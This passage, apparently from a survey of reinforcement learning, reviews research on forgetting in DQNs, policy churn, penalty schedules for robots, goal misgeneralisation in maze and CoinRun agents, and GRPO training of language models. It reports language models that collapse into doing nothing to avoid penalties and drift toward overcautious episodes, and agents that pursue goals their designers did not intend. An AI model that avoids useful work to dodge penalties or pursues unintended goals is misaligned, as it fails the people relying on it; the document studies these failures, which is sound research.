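Such an estimate would stay the same in a table, but in a neural network, training on other states keeps changing it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found that DQNs can stop avoiding states they still need to avoid.

Their simplest test, Adventure Seeker, puts a player on a hill. The reward at each step equals the player's height, from 0 to 1, but a player who goes past the top falls off and the episode ends. The DQN quickly learned to stop short of the edge, but later in training it switched to moving right from every position and fell again. In Cart-Pole, another pole-balancing task, the DQN kept failing, eventually at a constant rate.

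Lipton and colleagues attribute this to the agent's success. An agent that no longer falls collects no new examples of falling, and the old ones eventually drop out of the replay buffer. Even if the buffer kept everything, falls would make up a shrinking share of it. Training then no longer keeps the value estimates near the edge low. On this hill, rewards rise all the way to the top, so a network that extends the pattern will probably overvalue the edge. If rewards fell toward the edge instead, the agent might keep avoiding it even after forgetting the falls.

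Their remedy is a second network, the *fear model*, which predicts the probability $F(s')$ that a catastrophe will follow within a few steps. It trains on its own store of dangerous states, which it never discards. The agent's learning target becomes

$$r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the fear. In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 episodes. Simply replaying the old catastrophes more often had not helped.

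A fear model would also make avoidance last after the danger has gone. The agent stays away, so it adds no safe examples from the feared region, and its store of dangerous states doesn't change. Lipton and colleagues prove that fear reduces the average reward by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ if the best policy enters the feared region with probability at most $\varepsilon$. But if the hill gets a fence and the best policy now spends half its time near the top, their $\lambda$ of 40 gives a bound of 20, which guarantees nothing because the reward can't exceed 1.

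### Preferences that change by accident

A network's preferences also shift from one update to the next. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, compared DQN-type agents on Atari games before and after single updates, and found that the top-rated action changed in about 10% of states each time. They had asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates a change that large would take, and the median answer was 1,000. Over a typical run of ten million updates, the measured rate comes to about a million changes per state.

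They call this *policy churn*. It continued even after performance had levelled off, which means that much of it does not improve the policy. The most likely cause is the combination of noisy updates and a deep network, in which each update can affect every state. Churn fell sharply when they trained only a linear layer on top of frozen features.

Churn makes the agent explore. Schaul and colleagues turned off random choice after the first 2% of training, and the agents still did well in many games. When they also removed most of the churn from the agent's behaviour, by having it act on a copy of its network refreshed only every 120,000 frames, performance collapsed in most games. Churn may also take the agent to places that random choice can't, because a changed preference can last for several steps and carry the agent past more than one junction, while random choices at successive steps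 tend to cancel out.

But churn probably leads the agent mostly to actions whose estimates are close to the best. If the safe action's estimate is 1, an action at 0.9 would often overtake it, but one at −8.78 almost never would. Churn alone is therefore a poor way to recheck a severe penalty. Forgetting of the kind Lipton and colleagues found could first narrow the gap between the two estimates, and a small shift would then be enough to make the agent try the penalised action again.

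That return is useful if the danger has gone, because one visit gives the agent the evidence it was missing, and no designer had to plan the visit. If the danger is still there, the agent falls again, forgets the fall in time, and repeats it. A designer can't easily get the useful returns without the harmful ones, and can't control when they happen, whereas in value decay the forgetting rate sets the timing. Drift of either kind also stops when training stops, so a frozen agent won't return this way.

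Churn can also disrupt learning. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how unintended changes in values and in the policy reinforce each other, and reports that reducing them improved performance across a range of tasks and algorithms. This is consistent with the Atari results, because Schaul and colleagues found that agents had far more churn than they needed for exploration. Refreshing the acting copy only about once every 1,000 updates preserved most of the benefit.

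Most of these measurements come from agents that take the action with the highest estimated value. Schaul and colleagues suggest that agents with an explicit policy may churn less because their probabilities change more smoothly, though one preliminary test hinted at high churn in some of these agents too. If they are right, accidental changes would be little help to a policy that has become almost certain of its choices, as language models' policies often do during training.

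## Penalties raised and lowered during training

Designers sometimes change a reward to make training easier. A *penalty schedule* is a plan for raising or lowering the weight of a penalty during training. It is a kind of *curriculum*, a planned order of tasks or rewards, usually from easy to hard. Engineers use these schedules to train walking robots, which may otherwise learn to stand still because moving incurs penalties.

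### The robot that stands still

In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023) trained a small four-legged robot to move at whatever velocity a user commands. The robot is rewarded for matching the command and penalized for slipping, dragging its feet, tilting, wasting power and moving jerkily. Standing still avoids most of these penalties, and Aractingi and colleagues saw that the agent could neglect the velocity reward and do only that.

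Standing still also keeps part of the velocity reward, which is proportional to

$$e^{-\lVert V_{\text{cmd}} - V \rVert^2}$$

where $V_{\text{cmd}}$ is the commanded velocity and $V$ the robot's own. If the command is to go straight ahead at 0.5 metres per second, a motionless robot still gets 78% of the maximum. At 1.5 metres per second, it gets only 11%. Training begins with slow commands, so standing still loses least at the stage when the robot cannot yet walk.

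The remedy, which Aractingi and colleagues credit to Hwangbo and colleagues' work on another four-legged robot, is to phase the penalties in:

$$r = r_{\text{vel}} - k\,r_{\text{pen}}$$

Here $r_{\text{vel}}$ is the velocity reward, $r_{\text{pen}}$ is the sum of the penalties, and $k$ rises steadily from 0 to 1. To see why this helps, suppose the maximum velocity reward is 1. Under the slow command above, clumsy walking might earn 0.9 for velocity and incur penalties of 0.5, while skilled walking might earn 1 and incur 0.1.

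| Behaviour | Reward at $k = 0$ | Reward at $k = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Clumsy walking | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Skilled walking | 1.00 | 0.90 |

If $k$ is 1 from the start, a robot that can only walk clumsily gets more reward by standing, so it practises too little to become skilled and ends training standing. If $k$ starts at 0 and rises to 1, clumsy walking gets more reward than standing at first, so the robot keeps practising. It has to improve before $k$ passes 0.24, because after that standing gets more reward than clumsy walking. This second robot does improve in time, and it still walks when $k$ reaches 1.

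Aractingi and colleagues compared training with and without the schedule in simulation, with three runs of each. Agents with the schedule learned faster, reached a higher final reward and varied less from run to run. Those without it kept their penalties low but matched the commanded velocity poorly. A third group, trained without penalties, matched the command as well as the reward allowed but moved in ways that would have incurred heavy penalties.

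### A fall costs more than a step earns

A single large penalty can have the same effect. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a simulated two-legged body to cross ground with obstacles. It earned a reward for forward progress and incurred penalties for falling, for effort and for moving its head. Their agent, a version of soft actor-critic, keeps a separate value estimate for each of these components and adds them up:

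$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\,Q_i(s,a)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of component $i$. This allowed MacGlashan and colleagues to measure how much each component influenced the agent's choices. Early in training, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for progress, because an agent that moves at random falls often and hardly ever walks. The agent expected almost no progress, and it stood still.

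MacGlashan and colleagues raised the weight of the falling penalty from 0.01 to 1 during training. Over the first 200,000 updates, in ten trials, agents with this schedule made significantly more forward progress than agents with a constant weight, though the agent eventually learns to walk well without the schedule. It is unclear how long the penalty stayed low, because they report that the weight came close to 1 after a million updates, but their printed formula reaches 0.96 after only 5,000.

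### Why lowering a penalty is different

Suppose a designer decides that the penalties were too strict and lowers them for a robot that already stands still. If $k$ changes by $\Delta k$, the reward for an action changes by

$$-\Delta k\; r_{\text{pen}}(s,a)$$

so the agent's average reward changes in proportion to the penalties it currently incurs. A clumsy walker loses 0.5 per step when $k$ goes from 0 to 1, and every step gives it evidence of the change. A standing robot earns 0.78 before and after $k$ goes from 1 back to 0. Clumsy walking would now earn it 0.9, but nothing in its experience reveals this.

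Lowering a penalty should therefore be harder for an agent to discover than raising one. This is an inference from how the agents learn, not an experimental result. The Solo12 and two-legged schedules only raised their penalties, so they don't test this. A direct test would raise a penalty until the agent gave up some behaviour, lower it again, and measure how long the agent took to resume the behaviour. It would also need a comparison with new agents trained under the low penalty from the start.

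The inference applies most strongly to things an agent can stop doing altogether, such as falling or colliding. It applies less to power use, because a walking robot always uses some power, however strict the penalty. Aractingi and colleagues trained separate policies with different weights on power loss. With a weight of 0, the robot used 17.7 watts and its velocity error was 7.9%. With a weight of 10, it used 7.7 watts and the error was 19.8%. If a designer reduced that weight on a trained robot, every step would immediately incur a smaller penalty. Random variation in the robot's movements would produce some more vigorous steps, which would now bring more reward, so ordinary learning could probably adjust its gait to the new weight.

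Estimating the value of each reward component separately can also help an agent return to behavior it avoided under a higher penalty. Suppose MacGlashan and colleagues' agent stands before a gap and expects a value of 3 from the progress made by stepping across and −10 from falling, while standing still is worth 0. With a weight of 1 on falling, stepping is worth −7. If the designer cuts the weight to 0.1, stepping is worth 2, and the agent can prefer it immediately without testing the gap again. The agent's replay buffer also stores the reward components separately, so the old weight isn't built into past experience.

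But this works only when the change is in the weight. If someone put a soft mat in the gap, the estimate of −10 would be out of date until the agent fell. MacGlashan and colleagues also caution that the estimates describe the agent's current policy. An agent that usually stands still would expect to stop again after one step, so it might value the progress at 0.2 instead of 3. Stepping would then be worth −0.8 even with the lower weight, and the agent would keep standing still.

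In *Trajectory Optimization for Unknown Constrained Systems using Reinforcement Learning*, Ota, Jha and colleagues (2019) trained an industrial robot arm to reach into tight spaces, such as an open computer. They left out the penalty for collisions until the arm could reach its goal, then raised it gradually. They warn that changing the penalty gives the critic inconsistent targets, which could lead the policy to settle on a poor solution.

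To prevent this, they kept a separate store of the arm's best collision-free episodes. The policy learned to copy a stored action whenever the critic rated it above the policy's own choice. This store would probably make it harder for the agent to discover a later reduction in the collision penalty. If the designer dropped the penalty, the store would still contain only routes that avoid contact, and a critic with outdated estimates would keep rating their actions above the policy's own.

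### A first habit that outlasts its reward

A curriculum can also replace one kind of reward with another partway through training. Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning*, wanted simulated pedestrians to reach their goals with as little energy as possible, as people tend to. They modelled the energy a walker uses per second, for each kilogram of body weight, as

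$$2.23 + 1.26\,v^2$$

where $v$ is the walking speed. The constant is what the body uses at rest. Slow walkers pay it for longer and fast walkers use more on movement, so the most efficient speed is about 1.33 metres per second.

Agents that were penalised for energy use and had no reward for progress learned to stand still in all five test scenarios. Early in training, an agent seldom reaches its goal, so moving only adds to its energy use. Discounting makes this worse, because the energy saved by reaching the goal comes later. With the discount factor of 0.99 per step used here, a saving 200 steps away counts for only 13% of its full value. Standing still can therefore be the best policy for the discounted reward, even though it wastes energy over the whole episode.

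Kwiatkowski and colleagues added a reward for each bit of progress toward the goal and also tried training in two stages. For the first 200 training steps, agents were rewarded for progress and penalized for exceeding a comfortable speed, but not for using energy. Energy penalties then replaced the speed penalty. In both stages, agents were also rewarded for reaching the goal and penalized for collisions. The main two-stage version also penalized agents that had not reached their goal when time ran out. The table gives average energy scores from eight runs, where lower is better.

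| Scenario | Two stages | Two stages, no penalty for not finishing | Energy penalties from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a circle | 58.2 | 59.2 | 74.6 |
| Crossing corridors | 66.4 | 65.8 | 73.6 |
| Opposing streams in a corridor | 77.6 | 63.3 | 96.2 |
| Narrow gap | 95.0 | 114.8 | 105.6 |
| Moving car | 111.0 | 95.6 | 85.1 |

The main two-stage version did better than training with energy penalties from the start in four of the five scenarios. The last two columns are a fairer comparison, because those agents finished training under the same reward. In that comparison, the first stage clearly helped in three scenarios, but the differences in the narrow gap and car scenarios were small compared with the variation between runs.

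In the car scenario, agents have to wait for a moving obstacle to clear their path. Agents trained on energy from the start waited or walked behind it. Agents given the two-stage training learned to rush across in front during the first stage, and they mostly kept doing so after the switch. Their score of 111.0 was only slightly better than the 119.7 of agents that kept the speed penalty throughout.

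These agents did encounter the new reward, since rushing used energy on every trip, yet they did not learn to wait. Kwiatkowski and colleagues say it is hard to move gradually from rushing to waiting. An agent that rushed slightly less would probably collide with the car, so small changes would make things worse and only a large one would help. An agent may therefore keep an outdated habit even when it has evidence that the reward has changed.

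In another experiment, Kwiatkowski and colleagues first trained agents to cross the circle, then gave them energy penalties without any reward for progress or penalty for not finishing. The agents rapidly went back to standing still. When the same agents trained without discounting, they kept walking. The return to standing still fits the inference that agents readily discover a new penalty on something they do all the time. The researchers never removed the energy penalties, so the experiment can't show whether the motionless agents would have resumed walking.

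### Language models that stop trying

A language model can also minimise its penalties by doing nothing useful. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, call this the *inaction trap*. They trained a model with 30 billion parameters to prove theorems in Lean, a programming language that checks every step of a proof. One version was only penalised for steps that Lean rejected. By the end of training, it proved almost nothing in each of three runs, because a model that attempts no steps makes no errors. The model gave up no reward by not trying, unlike a hungry rat that stays on its platform and misses food.

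Adding a credit for useful steps prevented collapse in one of three runs. Three further versions, which rewarded progress and had no penalties, kept proving theorems in every run. The success rates varied a lot, so Li and Shi draw conclusions only about which versions avoided collapse.

They did not test whether lowering the penalty would revive a collapsed model, but their training method suggests it would not. The model makes several attempts at each task, and the advantage of each attempt is its reward minus the group's average. If every attempt does nothing, all the rewards are 0 and so are the advantages. Removing the penalty leaves them at 0. Adding a reward for finished proofs also makes no difference until at least one attempt succeeds.

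A demonstration can give a model experience with an action it never tries on its own. In a separate task, the model had to read an access-control file and request access before it could change a protected file. It never read the access file on its own, even when its instructions included the rule, and every method that relied on reward alone stayed at zero. After Li and Shi added a single scripted demonstration to training, the model succeeded on all the test tasks. No earlier penalty had caused this failure, but a demonstration might also help a model that avoids an action because of an earlier penalty.

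Penalties worked well when Li and Shi combined them with a reward for completing the task. In a test with real computer commands, a smaller model trained this way took 0.66 harmful actions per episode, compared with 3.71 without the penalty. Success rates were low and about the same with and without the penalty. Their full method also gives credit for following the rules, starts from a few scripted examples, and phases out the penalties and credits once the model reliably complies. In a multi-step file task, models trained with both at full strength throughout drifted toward long, overcautious episodes, while phasing them out protected the final success rate. The models whose penalties were phased out were still completing tasks as the penalties faded, so their training continued to produce evidence about what worked.

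### Cutting a penalty and letting one fade

Developers sometimes reduce penalties because a model has become too cautious. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a model with half a billion parameters to write social media posts about news articles. Posts earned more reward if they resembled ones that had done well with real readers. In the first run, the model wrote varied posts for about 80 steps. After step 100, all eight of its attempts at an article were the same title and link. They earned equal rewards, so the training signal fell to zero, as it would for Li and Shi's collapsed model.

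The model already received a penalty for copying the prompt, and Krishnan and Evans added others for attempts that were too alike and for repetition within a post. One post could receive several of these penalties, which together outweighed the positive rewards, typically between 0.1 and 0.8. The model began to echo its prompt and then its general instructions, apparently because familiar text was the safest thing to write.

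The researchers responded by cutting the penalties by 60–75%. They describe this as restoring the balance between penalties and rewards, but they don't report how the model wrote just before and just after the cut, or whether the same model recovered or they trained a new one. They also reworded the instructions the model had been repeating, which could explain some of any improvement. The size of the cut is uncertain too, because they give 0.85 both as the combined penalty that caused the trouble and as the maximum after they reduced it from 2.8. A combined penalty of 0.85 also breaks their own rule that combined penalties should stay below half the typical positive reward.

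Krishnan and Evans also report training a model that had already settled into safe, generic posts for 15 more steps on new, harder prompts. It began to include specific details again, though their evidence is one example about a company takeover. The intervention changed the prompts and left the penalties alone, so it may have worked by producing varied attempts for training to compare.

*My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty designed to be temporary. Its language model carries out household tasks in a text-based simulation, such as finding an object and heating it. After each attempt, the model lists its own mistakes, and the method estimates from past results how strongly each kind of mistake is associated with failure. It then penalises the steps where the mistakes occurred. The penalty stays constant for a short period, then jumps to its peak and declines smoothly to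 zero at the last of 160 updates.

Their main version also caps the total penalty for an attempt below the difference in reward between success and failure. Every step of a successful attempt therefore scores higher than any step of a failed one, so the model can't gain by giving up a success to avoid mistakes. Krishnan and Evans's penalties lacked this protection. The cap protects less when every attempt fails, because the penalties alone then determine which failure ranks highest.

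The model with the fading penalty completed 91.0% of 134 unseen tasks, compared with 79.1% for one whose penalty stayed constant. Zhu and colleagues caution that the runs differed in other ways, so the penalty schedule may not explain the whole difference. In the last ten updates, when the penalty was below about 2% of its peak, the model's episodes still averaged 12 steps, compared with about 22 for a model trained on task success alone. Some of that gap comes from the fading-penalty model's higher success rate, since failed attempts run to the limit of 30 steps. The rest is consistent with the model continuing to avoid wasted steps, such as returning to places it had already searched.

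Zhu and colleagues wanted the model to keep avoiding those steps, because wasted steps make success less likely even without the penalty. Their result therefore shows that a penalty's effect can outlast the penalty, but not whether a model would resume a behavior that had become worthwhile again. The model also had little time to return to old habits, because the penalty was below a tenth of its peak for only about the last 30 updates.

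## Maze agents given a second goal after the first

Designers can replace an agent's goal by training it on one task and then on another. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 96 small agents this way in mazes. The agents learned their second goal, but when they later had a choice, they often still went to objects that resembled the first.

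### Goals that the reward leaves open

A training reward often fits more than one goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game, on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had brought the same reward on every training level, so nothing in the agent's experience distinguished the two goals. *Goal misgeneralisation* is the term for this kind of failure, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designer did not intend.

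Unlike a stale value estimate, a misgeneralised goal can arise without any change in the reward. But both errors can last because the agent lacks the experience that would expose them. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random on just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the test.

The actor and the critic can also learn different wrong goals, so correcting one would not necessarily correct the other. In CoinRun, the critic gave the highest value to standing at the wall that ends the level, with or without a coin there. When the experimenters made the wall passable, the actor went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got that far.

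Observing bad rewards also doesn't help an agent that has stopped learning from them. DeepMind (2022) describes an agent that learned to visit spheres in the correct order by following an expert. After training, the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order, and the agent followed it while receiving negative rewards.

### Two stages of training and 276 tests

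Brown and Young's mazes are 8-by-8 grids, which the agent sees as a picture. Each maze contains a goal object with one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring). Reaching the object gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while every other step gives −0.1.

The researchers first trained 12 agents with PPO, one for each kind of object, for 3 million steps. They then copied each agent eight times and trained the copies for another 3 million steps, each on a different red or black object. This produced 96 two-stage agents, or 108 agents including the original 12. Rewards often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly. Some agents' rewards did not drop, because the new goal had a colour or shape that they already pursued.

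In the tests, each maze held two objects. Brown and Young added a fourth colour, green, and two new shapes, which made 24 kinds of object and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, or neither if it reached none within 200 steps. The agents had never faced such a choice in training, so they could have behaved erratically.

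To check, Brown and Young gave each agent a set of Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. If objects A and B have scores $V_A$ and $V_B$, the agent should choose A with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}$$

so a lead of 100 points means choosing A 64% of the time. Scores like these can't describe an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the scores picked the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, averaged over these agents and a further set described below. The preferences were therefore fairly consistent.

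A single score may hide variation between mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network trained with cheese always near the top right corner. The network went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. Features of the maze correctly predicted which one it would reach in 82.4% of cases, while always guessing the cheese was correct in 71.4%.

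### What the first stage leaves behind

Some features influenced the agents much more than others. An agent trained only on a red cross strongly preferred crosses of any colour to red objects of other shapes, whereas one trained only on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. On average, shape mattered more than colour. The cross had the strongest influence, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest.

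That ranking probably doesn't extend beyond this set-up. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on simplified versions of that task. When the line was green instead of red, some agents preferred the line and others the gem, although they differed only in their random seed. Screens make yellow by mixing red and green light, and much of the difference in preference came from which of the two an agent had learned to detect. Brown and Young used one seed for each sequence of goals, so their averages over many agents are better evidence than any single agent's result.

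The second finding is that agents keep values they learned in the first stage. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on the red cross. On average across all the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal ended with much higher scores than in matched agents whose first goal had lacked them. Agents trained on a wider variety of features also pursued more kinds of object.

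The third finding is that when the second goal shared a feature with the first, agents generally came to value the shared feature more but learned to value the new feature only a little. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Brown and Young compare this to plasticity loss, but a simpler explanation may be enough. An agent that already goes to red things reaches the red cross without learning anything about crosses. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*.

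### A model with 57 numbers

Brown and Young's *latent policy gradient* model predicts an agent's choices from its sequence of goals, without running the network. It gives each colour and each shape a value, and an object is worth the sum of its two values. If the goal is the only object present and is worth $v$, the agent reaches it with probability $e^v/(1+e^v)$. The model simulates training by adjusting the values to raise this probability. A bonus for randomness, with weight $\tau$, stops the probability from reaching 1, so the goal's value settles at $1/\tau$. With the fitted $\tau$ of 0.698, that value is 1.43, which gives an 81% chance of reaching the goal. Each later stage of training starts from the values at the end of the previous stage.

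If $u$ lists the values of the features and $\phi$ marks the two that the goal has, a whole stage of training comes to

$$u_{\text{new}} = u + \frac{1/\tau - \phi\cdot u}{\phi\cdot K\phi}\;K\phi$$

The numerator is the goal's shortfall, the gap between its present value and 1.43. The table $K$ sets how the model divides the gain between features. Each feature's diagonal entry acts as its learning rate, which is 8.88 for the cross, 4.52 for red, 3.50 for diamond and 1.59 for black. The entries for pairs of different features are mostly much smaller, so training on one feature has little effect on most others. The model has 57 fitted numbers: 55 that determine $K$, one for $\tau$ and one for the starting values.

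With these fitted numbers, the formula gives the following values when the red diamond and the red cross come in either order.

| Training so far | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.11 | −0.65 | −0.27 |
| Red diamond | 0.67 | 0.76 | −0.71 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.15 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Red cross | −0.19 | −0.75 | 1.63 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.13 | 0.30 | 1.30 |

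When the red cross comes first, its shortfall is 2.82, and most of the gain goes to the cross shape. When it comes second, red is already valuable, so the shortfall is only 1.47 and the cross shape's value ends at 0.28 instead of 1.63. An agent choosing between a blue diamond and a blue cross should favour the shape it trained on first, even though it trained on the other more recently. If it trained on the diamond first, it should choose the diamond in about 61% of the episodes in which it reaches either object. If it trained on the cross first, it should choose the cross in about 73%.

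The real agents showed the same kind of order effect. When two goals shared a feature, the agents often valued the cross much less if it was part of the second goal. Order made little difference if the goals shared nothing. The model does not match the agents exactly, since it values red and diamond about equally after training on the red diamond, while the real agent clearly favoured red.

Brown and Young measured the model's errors with a score that is zero for perfect predictions.

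| Method | Error on all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Same model, ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Same model, using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Ignoring the first stage makes the model's predictions much worse, which is strong evidence that this stage still affects behaviour. Ignoring the order of the stages barely changes the predictions' accuracy on the full set, so order effects explain only a small part of the differences between agents. Fitting separate scores directly to each agent's choices lowers the error to 0.092, so the model also doesn't capture some of the structure in those choices. With near-ties excluded, the model correctly predicts the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, or 79.0% when Brown and Young counted only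 episodes in which the agent reached one of the two objects.

These results all come from one learning algorithm and one network design with 4.8 million parameters, in mazes of 64 squares with at most two goals. Treating an object's value as the value of its colour plus the value of its shape is suited to objects with exactly those two parts, but goals such as "be honest" may have no comparable parts.

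### Putting the old goal back in the maze

In these two-stage runs, no second-stage maze contained the old goal, so the reward for reaching it didn't fall. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross lost nothing by still valuing blue diamonds. In the model, the second stage lowers the blue diamond's value only from 1.43 to 1.17.

If agents keep pursuing the old goal because they get no evidence against it, leaving the old object in the maze without a reward should weaken that goal. Brown and Young trained 190 more agents, some in one stage and some in two, with a *distractor*, an object that gives no reward. Each step of a detour to it still reduces the agent's total reward by 0.1. In the model, a distractor loses value in proportion to the probability that the agent chooses it. If the blue diamond stays in the maze as a distractor during the second stage, its value falls below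 zero, the value of reaching no object. An agent that still overvalued the diamond would choose it more often, which would correct the overestimate.

The evidence for this prediction is indirect. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents trained without distractors, it still predicted the results for agents trained with distractors well, with an error of 0.154, compared with 0.366 when assuming equal chances. That supports the rule, but they did not compare it with a version that ignores distractors or report separate results for an old goal reused as a distractor. A direct test would train two copies of the same first-stage agent on the same new goal, one with the old object present and one without it.

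Missing evidence can't be the whole explanation, because networks often lose skills they don't practise. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated robot arm that could already do the last two parts of a four-part task. While learning the first two parts, it rapidly lost the last two, although it had encountered nothing that contradicted them. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents trained with PPO, the algorithm Brown and Young used, lost much of their skill at perpendicular parking after training switched to diagonal parking. Agents trained with soft actor-critic kept their earlier skills for as long as the replay buffer held enough old samples.

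Agents may have kept more of their old values in the mazes because both stages required the same skill, walking to an object, and only the object changed. The second stage continued to train that skill and gave the agent no reason to avoid the old object. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) found that language models trained on one set of preferences and then another also keep part of the first, and that how much they keep depends on the order.

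A designer who wants to remove an old goal therefore has to include situations in which pursuing it loses reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how common these situations must be. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a share $\alpha$ of training levels separates the intended goal from a substitute, an agent that pursues the substitute everywhere loses at most $\alpha$ on average. Training that stops within $\alpha$ of the best possible reward may therefore produce that agent. In two of the paper's maze tasks, the wrong goal persisted until about 10% of levels separated the two goals, and in a third it persisted until about 1% did.

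They then selected the training levels where the agent's regret was highest. An agent with the wrong goal does badly on the levels that separate the two goals, so the method trains it on more of them. In a maze where the cheese was usually in one corner, every version of this method worked when only 1% of the original levels had the cheese elsewhere.

To calculate regret, the method needs to know the best possible reward on a level. In practice, it estimates this from the highest reward the agent has earned there. This failed in a task where a mouse collects keys to open chests and only the chests bring reward. On the separating levels, which had many keys and few chests, the agent seldom did well even by chance, so the estimate was too low to show how much reward it was missing. One version of the method then did worse than choosing levels at random. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead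 calculated the best possible reward from each maze's layout, the same version worked in all three tasks, at every nonzero share of separating levels they tried.

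## Language models trained in successive stages

Like Brown and Young's maze agents, language models often learn one task by reinforcement and then another. A language model's state is the text so far, and its action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word. When the model finishes an answer, a program scores the answer, for example by checking a mathematical result or running tests on code. The model learns only from answers it writes itself, so a later stage of training can reinforce a good answer only if the model still writes it sometimes.

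### Scoring answers against each other

A common method is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where $R_i$ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every token in an answer gets the same advantage. The group's average replaces the value network that PPO would train, which saves memory.

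Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If one answer in a group of 16 is correct, its advantage is about 3.9, and each wrong answer's is about −0.26. If eight are correct, each correct answer's advantage is only 1 and each wrong answer's is −1, so training reinforces a correct answer more strongly when it is rare in its group.

If all 16 answers earn the same reward, whether they are all wrong or all right, the group gives no signal, as happened with Li and Shi's collapsed theorem prover. Such groups are common. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) describes two runs in which the model wrote four answers per question and 1,152 per training step. At the last step recorded, only 432 answers in one run and 240 in the other belonged to groups with differing rewards.

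GRPO keeps no value estimates and calculates each group's average reward from new answers, so it has no stored estimates based on old rewards. However, an answer's probability can be out of date if training lowered it under an earlier reward.

### When the better answer never turns up

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. A earned 1 and B earned 0, and training reduced B's probability to 0.001. The designer then swaps the rewards. B appears in $1 - 0.999^{16}$, or about 1.6%, of groups of 16 sampled answers. In the other 98.4%, every answer is A and earns 0, and the model does not change. If B's probability is one in a million and each batch has 512 groups, B appears about once in 122 batches.

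Here the reward for the preferred answer has fallen. The Q-learning agent in the safe-and-risky example detected such a fall within six tries. GRPO provides no signal, because it compares answers within a group and they all became worse together. A critic would provide one, since it would still predict a reward of 1. But when a softmax policy gives A a probability of 99.9%, the update from each bad result shrinks about a thousandfold.

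Batches can also be much smaller. Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, trained a model to answer questions by searching the web and inspecting images. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, so a strategy with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any one attempt would turn up about once in 1,950 steps. Their training lasted 25 steps. For most of the run, generating the attempts took about 25 minutes per step, and at that rate the strategy would appear about once in 34 days.

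Some methods replace groups that give no signal. *DAPO* (2025) describes a GRPO variant that keeps sampling questions until every group in the batch contains both right and wrong answers. This makes training more efficient, but as *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out, it tends to discard the hardest questions, which the model nearly always fails. After the swap above, DAPO would discard the question about A and B 98.4% of the time. *Reinforce-Ada* instead gives hard questions more attempts, which raises the chance of finding a rare success.

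Even a group with mixed rewards can miss a good answer. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often. If a model answers correctly with probability $\mu$, and uses one particular correct method with probability $\tau$, the chance that a group of $N$ answers produces an update without including that method is

$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N$$

With $\mu = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.01$, this is 49% for groups of two, 92% for groups of eight and 8% for groups of 256. Very small groups often give no signal, and very large ones usually include the method.

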